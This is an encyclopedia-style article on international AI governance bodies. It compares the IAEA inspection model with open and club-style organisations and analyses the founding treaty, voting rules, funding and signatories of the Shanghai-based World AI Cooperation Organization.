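# International AI governance bodies with open membership, and the split between the United States and China

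## From the nuclear agency model to AI bodies open to every state

States govern AI internationally by comparing evidence on its risks, negotiating rules and standards, sharing know-how and computing power, and coordinating on the chips and minerals it depends on. No single organisation is in charge of this work. By late 2026 the field included a United Nations scientific panel, an American-led declaration on supply chains (Pax Silica), and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China proposed in July 2025. Some bodies admit any state that applies, while others choose their members. China has backed an open body, and the United States has formed groups with narrower membership.

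In 2023, when AI companies and world leaders began seriously discussing international AI governance, much of the talk was about an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

### What the nuclear agency does

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this a dual mandate, because the agency both spreads a technology and polices it.

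The IAEA does this policing through safeguards, which its *Safeguards explained* defines as technical measures for verifying that a state keeps its legal promise not to misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state then declares in an initial report what kinds of nuclear material it holds and how much. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the agency verifies that this declaration is correct and complete.

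Checking that a state's declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete. To check that it is correct, inspectors compare what they see at a facility with what the state has declared, install seals and cameras, and return to check them, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains. To show that nothing is missing, the agency needs wider powers. An extra legal document, the Additional Protocol, lets the IAEA give assurances that a state has no undeclared material or activities, with help from environmental samples and satellite images.

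If a state limits access or cannot explain what inspectors find, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, and diplomatic pressure or sanctions may follow, as Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) describes. The agency's Board of Governors has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency cannot punish states. It relies on the consent of the states it inspects, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an "IAEA for AI" would face the same constraint.

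What the inspectors can conclude varies considerably from state to state. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude only that 61 states' declared material remained in peaceful use that year, because it was still evaluating whether those states had anything undeclared. It could draw no conclusions about three NPT states that had no comprehensive agreement in force. The agency can also lose access to a state. Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in September 2026 that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. He said it had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June.

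### An IAEA for AI, and the case against it

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems far more capable than people. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quoted the core of the plan. An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. In the same period, UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with the risk of nuclear war, and Belfield lists him and the Pope among those who proposed an AI version of the IAEA in mid-2023. Nobody had yet worked out a detailed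 design, and critics soon objected.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. The most common objection is that AI is harder to measure than uranium, a physical substance that inspectors can weigh and detect. Software is diffuse and changes fast, and even chips, which are physical, are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. When a developer releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can also copy and run the model, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

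A second difficulty is that private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from its early days. An agency whose agreements are with governments would have to work through those governments to oversee the companies. Critics also doubt that states agree enough about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had convinced them of the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone drafted the IAEA's statute.

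*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on work by Klein and Patrick, summarises the bargain behind nuclear inspections. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in exchange the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accepted safeguards. An AI agency that offered only inspection would give most states little reason to join. The great powers would need a reason as well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. On their account, the NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

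Defenders of the idea reply that inspectors need not count software, because they can count the computing clusters that produce it. Belfield gives the fullest version of this argument. Developers train the largest models in data centres with huge numbers of specialised chips. If past trends held, a leading training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times the computation of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Few firms could hide a run of that size. The equipment also comes from a small number of firms. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list have between six and 59 manufacturers each. An agency could therefore monitor training runs much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium enrichment. In one technique, an auditor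 would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared job, without revealing the content of the work.

Belfield also proposes a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. As in the nuclear bargain, states would accept limits in exchange for access.

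This answers part of the criticism. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if more computing power stops producing better models, if developers learn to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Counting clusters also does nothing about models already released. The states that control the chips must set any rule about who may import them. This brings back the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, with China now the state being asked to trust its rival.

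The IAEA model still has supporters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the agency's layered verification as its model for controlling computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency founded on a "Grand Bargain", with immediate talks between Washington and Beijing and a first version by 2028. Altman said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that countries might need a body resembling the IAEA to coordinate their work on AI, and that it should be able to react quickly when conditions change (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). His terms were softer than in 2023, when he stressed inspections and audits.

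That September a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Speaking in Barbados in November, Guterres urged states to agree on a multilateral framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he specifically asked for a shared understanding of risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and openness about serious incidents, requests that fall well short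 of a right to inspect states.

The largest obstacle is US opposition. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes an administration that rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies but leaves some room for voluntary cooperation. Without the United States, an inspectorate would have far fewer major AI companies to inspect, because OpenAI and most of its main rivals are based there.

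### Other jobs, and who gets to join

An international body can do more than inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four models from earlier research: a scientific assessment body, an organisation for standards and monitoring, an initiative for development and access, and a joint safety research project. The bodies that states have set up or are using for AI fit this list only roughly, and the list needs two more functions.

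Scientific assessment means gathering experts to report on what is known, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the new UN panel on AI do. Standard-setting means agreeing on benchmarks that national regulators or companies then apply. It can include monitoring, which may be light. Belfield contrasts an IAEA-style agency, which would check individual firms and data centres, with an organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues, which would certify whole jurisdictions, as in civil aviation. Capacity building covers training, technical help, advice and access to computing for states with few AI resources. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is the usual comparison. Participants at the Barbados meeting proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI.

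The two additions are political dialogue, where governments state their positions and test each other's, and supply-chain coordination, where states that make or need chips and minerals align their policies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls exports of sensitive nuclear goods, is an older example of supply-chain coordination, and Pax Silica is a newer one.

These functions suit different memberships. A training programme or a scientific report benefits from including more countries, but a group that wants to keep a technology from certain countries has to be able to exclude them.

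An open body, as the term is used here, lets any state apply or sign, with no test of its political system, laws or alliances. A club admits only states that its members select or that meet set conditions. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large market democracies, has its roots in a 1975 summit at Rambouillet, France. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" for small-group diplomacy in 1992, and *New Multilateralism* (2021) finds that the change since then is in the number and importance of such informal groups.

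A club of similar states can agree faster and require more of its members, but it has less legitimacy. Hatz records the criticism that AI frameworks built on a club of advanced states risk deepening the divide between countries. Critics of the nuclear order have made the same charge. An open body can claim to speak for more of the world but will struggle to agree on anything demanding. Even with open membership, some states can have more power over decisions than others, since votes, budgets and senior posts can all be unequal.

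### Signing, ratifying and being bound

Counts of "members" can mislead, because joining a treaty organisation takes several steps. A state first signs the text to record its support, but if the treaty requires ratification, the signature does not yet bind the state to it. The state agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home, often by a parliament. A state that did not sign in time can normally join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications specified in its text, and from then on it binds only the states that have completed the process. A state joins a non-binding declaration just by signing it.

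The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that China initiated, went through the whole sequence. Twenty-one Asian countries signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent, on 24 October 2014. About nine months later, when the bank had 57 prospective founding members, governments began signing its treaty, the articles of agreement. Callaghan and Hubbard (2016) counted 53 signatures when they wrote. The bank came into legal existence on 25 December 2015 and opened the following month. In March 2017, the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, a briefing for the US Congress, still put membership at 52. Five of the 57 had not finished joining nearly two years after China announced them as founders.

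### Why states found rival bodies

When several bodies deal with one subject, a state can engage in forum shopping, choosing the body most likely to give it the result it wants. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, treat this as part of a wider pattern in which states use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. They set three conditions, which exclude disputes within a single organisation. First, an institution with established rules already exists in the field. Second, a coalition dissatisfied with it, which may include its own members, moves its activity to a different institution, either existing or newly created. Third, the rules of the second institution conflict with those of the first or significantly modify them.

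The challenge can take two forms. In regime shifting, the coalition moves to a body that already exists. Rich countries did this with intellectual property in the 1980s. They wanted stronger patent protection, but the World Intellectual Property Organization gave each country one vote, and developing countries were using theirs to press for weaker standards. So the rich countries moved the subject to world trade negotiations, where they could offer tariff cuts and threaten to withhold them. The resulting 1994 agreement, known as TRIPS, set minimum intellectual property standards for every member of the World Trade Organization, and the World Intellectual Property Organization was soon helping countries comply with it.

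In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new body. Morse and Keohane's examples include the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Founders can keep control of a new body by admitting only like-minded states or arranging the votes in their favour. They can also write a mandate that suits them.

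A dissatisfied coalition can produce a rival institution only if it has a workable alternative, which usually requires states with money or leverage. Even then, the old institution will often adapt because it stands to lose authority. Morse and Keohane expect a contest when it fails to adapt, either because it does not believe the threat or because a member with a veto blocks the change.

The first of their conditions is the doubtful one for AI, because in 2025 no AI institution had the standing that the World Bank has in development lending. A new AI organisation may be challenging older bodies and their principles, or it may be filling a gap, and it can be hard to tell which from outside.

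### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a precedent

The AIIB fits the theory better. Chinese leaders had argued for years that the international financial institutions did not reflect their country's economic weight. In December 2010, members of the International Monetary Fund approved a reform that would raise China's contributions and voting power, but the US Congress did not pass it until 2015. China proposed the AIIB in October 2013, and the Congressional Research Service says some observers, including members of Congress, link the proposal directly to Congress's delay. A non-Chinese participant in the negotiations told the *Financial Times* in 2014 that Beijing wanted "its own World Bank that it can control itself".

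The United States urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It cited poor transparency, doubts about lending and environmental safeguards, and Beijing's influence, according to VOA. Britain still applied on 12 March 2015, the first G7 country to do so, and the White House accused it of a "constant accommodation" of China, as Dawn's *US attacks UK over China stance* reported. China had set a deadline of 31 March for founders, which gave hesitant governments a reason to decide quickly. France, Germany and Italy followed. Brookings' *Joining the club* put the number of founding states at 26 in mid-March; a month later it was 57. They included four of the five permanent members of the Security Council and 14 of the 28 countries then in the European Union, according to Gulf Times' *China gains more allies in Europe for development bank*. In the G7, only the United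 States, Japan and Canada did not join as founders.

The Obama administration later softened its position and encouraged the established banks to work with the new one on standards. By March 2017 the AIIB expected about 25 more countries to join within the year, and Canada was a possible member. The bank was almost open in the sense above, but applicants had to belong to the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank.

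In its first year or so, the bank did not depart very far from the older lenders. Its governance resembled theirs, and it shared the financing of its initial projects with them and relied on their expertise in policy and procedure. By January 2017 it had approved nine projects worth $1.7 billion. As European countries joined, Chinese officials also stopped presenting the bank as part of the Belt and Road programme, Xi Jinping's plan for trade routes across Eurasia, although its projects still lay largely along those routes.

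China held 28.7% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and India, the next largest shareholder, held 8.3%. No other multilateral development bank had as wide a gap in votes between its two largest shareholders.

The older institutions renewed their efforts in infrastructure lending after China proposed the AIIB, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, which uses development finance as one of its cases, argues that founding a rival institution can lead to an accommodation that years of complaint had not produced, because doing something so expensive shows that the dissatisfied states are serious. The timing of the renewed lending efforts is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

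The AIIB precedent applies less well to AI. A former economics director at the US National Security Council, cited by the Congressional Research Service, expected the bank to largely follow international standards because it had European members and made loans jointly with banks that already applied those standards. An organisation that offers training and advice makes no joint loans, so it would be under much less pressure to follow existing rules.

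## How the World AI Cooperation Organization is built

WAICO went from a speech to a signed treaty in less than a year, while the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took more than a year and a half. This may be partly because WAICO's founders postponed decisions on the budget, the rules of procedure and the powers of the chair. Members cannot make these decisions until the treaty takes effect, which requires three ratifications. By early December 2026, only China's was publicly known.

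### From a speech to a treaty

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces the organisation to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China put forward in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, singles out two of the principles: that other countries should respect a state's sovereignty over how it deploys AI, and that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN framework to narrow the gap between countries. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to shape an alternative to the existing rules, which is close to what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. António Guterres, speaking in Shanghai the day after the signing, described WAICO more favourably, as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates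 first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He called on countries to coordinate on AI's development and security, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organization* reported. The headquarters would provisionally be in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. There was little detail at the time, and Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* noted that the charter was not yet public.

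Xi Jinping raised the idea again on 1 November 2025 at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 17 June 2026, at a press conference on a government white paper about global governance, officials said they were speeding up preparations for the organisation. They presented it as a response to calls from the Global South to close the "digital and intelligent divide", CGTN (2026) reported.

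Four weeks later, on 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding treaty, the Shanghai agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, although the reference to the Charter and Guterres's attendance linked it to the UN.

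More signatures followed, and China now counts 38 founding members. States that signed early are founding members whether or not they have ratified the agreement. Even specialists confuse signing with acceding. SESEC writes that eight countries "acceded" after the ceremony and lists 37 "member states", but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that representatives of five of those countries signed the agreement on 31 July. Such a signature still needs ratification.

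### What the organisation is for

The fullest legal commentary so far comes from Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. Magliveras identifies four purposes of WAICO under Article 2. The first is to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all. The second is to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development. The third is to make AI technologies and services more accessible and so bridge the divide between countries. The fourth is to address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

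Article 3 turns these purposes into six functions:

- building a platform that matches supply and demand among member states;
- cooperation on capacity building;
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, building policy consensus, promoting interoperability and sharing good practice;
- scientific and technical cooperation, including joint work on open-source AI;
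- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's own process;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

Much of this is development work. Ma said in 2025 that drafting guidelines would come first, but SESEC reported in August 2026 that the priorities were capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, speaking about the organisation on 9 November, emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that most commentators are wrong to start by treating WAICO as a body for setting norms, since rules and standards are only one of its pillars.

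That pillar could still become a large one, because the third function covers national strategies, rules and technical standards. One signatory already reads it ambitiously. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026), from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, lists "developing unified approaches to technical standards" among the core functions. Magliveras goes further and considers what would happen if WAICO produced binding principles and guidelines, which it could do without a new treaty. The UN could then hardly leave WAICO's work out of any legal instrument on AI. But this depends on several conditions being met. Article 3, as Magliveras summarises it, is about aligning, coordinating and building consensus, and a government outvoted on a technical standard could reasonably argue that it had never agreed to let a majority bind it.

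Article 3, which sets out WAICO's functions, also limits them to civilian AI. Article 2 has no such limit. The restriction keeps military AI off the agenda, which probably made the treaty easier to sign for governments with very different alliances. It does not restrict what members build for their armed forces, even though the same model can often be used by both an office and an army.

### The Council, the Secretariat and the votes

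Article 5 creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and it can give observer status to states outside the organisation and to other intergovernmental bodies, as SESEC notes. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no further detail on what the Chairperson may do and presumes that the Council will settle this in its rules of procedure.

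Article 7 governs how the Council makes decisions. A plenary session is valid only if at least two-thirds of all member states attend. The members first seek consensus, which in international organisations usually means that nobody present formally objects. They vote only if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", and a proposal then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Someone will have to judge when that point has been reached, and if it is the Chairperson, the post will matter more than its brief description suggests.

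The attendance and votes the rule requires depend on how many states have ratified, because signatories that have not ratified are not yet members. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend to reach two-thirds. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but that is only 65% of 20. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, since 13 out of 19 is a little over 68%.

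The same correction applies to the commentary's most striking example. If only three states had ratified, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a decision could pass with a single member in favour. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because if both voted, one vote in favour would be only half and the proposal would fail.

| Member states | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass, if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass, if every member votes | Votes against that block, if every member votes |
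|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions change these numbers a great deal. In the UN General Assembly, a member that abstains counts as present but not voting. If the WAICO Council treats abstentions the same way, as most international bodies would, a proposal passes when the votes for it are at least double the votes against. If 26 of 38 members attend and eight vote in favour, four vote against and 14 abstain, the proposal passes with the support of about a fifth of the membership. One vote in favour and 25 abstentions would also be enough, unless the rules of procedure set a minimum number of votes.

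Governments tend to abstain when they would rather not offend anyone. In the WAICO Council, an abstention would make it easier for the remaining members to reach two-thirds, so a group that wanted to stop a proposal would have to vote against it or stay away. If 13 members of a 38-member Council stayed away, the 25 present would be one short of a quorum.

### Who pays

Under Article 9, WAICO has three sources of funding: yearly contributions from members, contributions from non-members, and "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes the last phrase to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, other states or other international organisations.

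The founders borrowed the scale for the members' share from the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU sorts its members into ten contribution classes, with an additional class for the least developed countries. Higher classes carry more contribution units, and each member pays for the units of its class. In a hypothetical case, if the budget were $10 million and all the members' classes added up to 200 units, each unit would cost $50,000 and a country in a 20-unit class would pay $1 million. The WAICO Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay, so its final scale could differ from the UPU's.

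Magliveras finds it hard to see why the founders chose this model for an AI organisation. Convenience is a plausible reason. Nearly every state belongs to the UPU and already has a class, and the UPU lists the classes in the annexes to its yearly budget, so WAICO's founders did not have to negotiate a scale from scratch. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) also based its members' contributions on their UPU classes until 2018, though this is less surprising for a postal body. APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025) shows that the union is still looking for a "sustainable, fair and equitable" system and that the UPU scale and members' level of development are among the factors to consider, so borrowing a scale may only postpone the argument over how much each member should pay.

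Article 9 allows outside contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities. The Council must approve the money, and the money must not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter the organisation's purposes and functions. An AI company could therefore help to fund a body that also runs a marketplace for AI. Whether the second requirement would cover this conflict of interest depends on financial regulations that the Council has yet to adopt.

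### Joining, starting and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria for joining. WAICO is therefore an open body by the definition used earlier, and more open than the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose applicants first had to belong to one of two other banks. Applicants still need the Council's approval. If the Council decides under the ordinary voting rule, a third of the members could keep an applicant out, even though the agreement gives them no grounds for judging it. States that did not sign the agreement can join by accession under the same article.

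Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, a very low number for a world organisation. According to Magliveras, this allows an early start but also carries a risk. Nobody can know when the remaining signatories will ratify, and a Council of three members with a quorum of two could become a bilateral arrangement in practice. If membership then failed to grow, the organisation's future would be in doubt.

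The first few states to ratify may write most of the rules. The Council adopts the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, sets the scale of contributions, elects the Chairperson and approves new members. A country whose parliament takes two years to approve the agreement could join after all of this is done. Later members could reopen these decisions only by consensus or a two-thirds majority. China might prefer to wait for more members before the Council decides anything important, since decisions by three states would carry little weight with the rest, but the entry-into-force rule does not require it to wait.

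A member can leave under Article 17 by giving written notice and naming a withdrawal date at least a year ahead. It must still meet the obligations it had already taken on, including any unpaid contributions.

### What the agreement does not contain

Magliveras's commentary describes no inspection powers. Unlike the IAEA model, the agreement sets up no inspectorate, and it does not give the Secretariat the task of checking what members or their companies do. The organisation's purposes and functions do not include a cap on the size of training runs, a list of forbidden uses or a duty to test models before release. The only continuing obligation the commentary singles out is payment, and it mentions no penalty for members that ignore the organisation's guidance.

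The Council could set up a subsidiary body to do some of this work. But it could hardly send inspectors into a country without that country's consent, and the project favors national control. The 2023 initiative put national sovereignty near the top. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning commission, said in November 2026 that Beijing wanted every country to develop AI systems that suit its own culture and needs, as China.org.cn's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026) reported. A common technical limit enforced by inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that goal.

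These gaps are probably part of the attraction for most governments. Members pay a yearly fee and may receive training and technology, and they don't have to change any laws before joining. The agreement offers a place to discuss restraining the most dangerous AI systems, but little more. Blablová points to studies which found that some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. Because people in many countries now use those Chinese models, she thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing, though that would depend on its members choosing to do so.

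### How much of it is China's

China formally has one vote on the Council. In a Council of 38, that would be 2.6% of the votes, compared with the 28.7% it held at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where voting power depended largely on capital. China has no veto. Like any member, it could hold up a consensus, but in a vote with all 38 members present it would need 12 others to block a proposal. Even in a Council of three, the other two members could outvote it. On paper, the organisation is more equal than the bank and much of the international system that Chinese officials complain about.

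Critics worry about other kinds of power. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. That state, China, will host the Secretariat and, unless the members agree otherwise, is well placed to supply many of the staff and first drafts. China is also the most likely source of money, although the treaty makes this harder to trace. Members' contributions are set by class, and the top class limits what the biggest member owes. Article 9 also allows contributions from governments, but Magliveras presumes that this means governments outside the organisation. If so, much of what China gives may never pass through WAICO's budget.

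The first offers came at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, where Xi said that China would provide training and seminars for developing countries, create cooperation centres with other regions and deploy an AI-powered weather warning system. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts the number of training places at 5,000. The Council has no say over these national programmes, but countries hoping for training places may still take China's offer into account when they vote.

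Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, makes the broadest case for concern in the CEIAS collection. Caster argues that institutions shape what counts as good practice by bringing governments together, training their officials, setting technical standards and coordinating research. WAICO could therefore spread Chinese approaches, including state control of information, without replacing any existing forum. Its members would grow used to those approaches there and then promote them in more influential bodies. Magliveras cites a similar suggestion from the Carnegie Endowment that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN debates.

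Blablová is more sceptical about how much of WAICO is new. She writes that, on present evidence, it seems mostly to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. If Chinese norms spread, she expects them to do so through infrastructure and models rather than documents. China's cheap, freely downloadable models are already widespread, and a country that builds public services on them adopts some of the developers' choices about safety and content without voting on those choices.

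The platform for matching supply with demand will mainly connect Chinese suppliers with buyers in the other member countries. Xinhua put the value of China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, while SESEC observes that most of the other members have limited technological capabilities. The buyers may want this arrangement, but it also means that standards that happen to suit Chinese products would find support in the Council without any pressure from Beijing.

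China faces limits too. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the same collection that it is hard to charge for models anyone can download, and that fierce competition keeps Chinese AI companies' margins low. These companies may lack the money to support Beijing's ambitions for long.

Equal votes offer some protection, mainly against decisions that a large minority is willing to oppose openly. They offer much less protection against influence over the agenda, drafts and contracts. Who holds that influence will depend largely on who runs the Secretariat, where its staff come from and how much of the work members pay for jointly.

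### China's ratification and the wait for two more

On 6 November 2026, 113 days after the signing, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Chinese officials presented the speed of ratification as a sign of good faith. Guo said that China, as initiator and host, had shown "sincere willingness and firm commitment" by going first. A commentary in China's *Economic Daily* (2026) argued that cooperation on governing AI could not wait, because the technology was advancing quickly while the rules remained fragmented and developing countries had too small a part in making them. But ratification was easy for China, because its government had written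 the proposal, the seat is in its largest city, and its legislature does not normally refuse such requests. Further ratifications would be better evidence of how much other governments want the organisation.

China may still have a step to take after the vote in Beijing. A state normally becomes bound by a treaty only after it deposits a formal instrument of ratification, which can happen some time after its legislature votes. Neither Xinhua's report of the vote nor Guo's remarks three days later mentioned a deposit.

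WAICO has signatories and a host city, but until the agreement enters into force it has no legal members, so no Council can meet. In August, SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng said that China was working to bring it into operation, and on 9 November Guo still described it as being set up. By early December China had not announced a head of the Secretariat, a budget or a date for the first Council session.

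## Which states signed the Shanghai agreement, and why

China counts 38 signatories of the Shanghai agreement, and the fullest published list includes 37. Most are middle-income countries in Asia and Africa. The governments that explained their decision cited development and access to technology. But signing required very little, and countries that did not sign also receive much of what China offers. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government wants from WAICO, or of how far it will follow China's lead.

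### From 29 signatures to 38

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. China had been promoting the organisation for almost a year, but no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference that opened in Shanghai the next day drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. Many of the governments represented there did not sign, because they were either unwilling or not ready.

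Several of the first signatories sent senior officials. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the presidential office.

A second group signed two weeks later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers with digital portfolios. Ambassadors to China signed for Dominica, Iran, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania, and a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence, signed for Vietnam. An ambassador's signature counts as much as a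 minister's, and these governments may have used their embassies only for convenience, but the choice suggests that they saw no need to treat the signing as a special occasion.

The thirty-eighth signatory is harder to identify. The list that SESEC published in August has 37 names. About a month after the ceremony, The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* put the total at 38, citing the *South China Morning Post*, but did not name the newest member. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the figure on 9 November, according to Xinhua, but did not name the newest member either.

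WAICO therefore gained nine signatories in its first month and apparently none between mid-August and early November. China's count of "founding members" might exclude countries that signed in the autumn, but Guo mentioned none when inviting more countries to join on the same occasion. In the week of the signing, Salvemini wrote in the newsletter *Two Symphonies, One World* that China wanted 40 or 50 members. WAICO is close to 40, but the governments that were easiest to persuade have probably signed already.

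### Who the signatories are

SESEC's list counts Russia as Asian and Georgia as European.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
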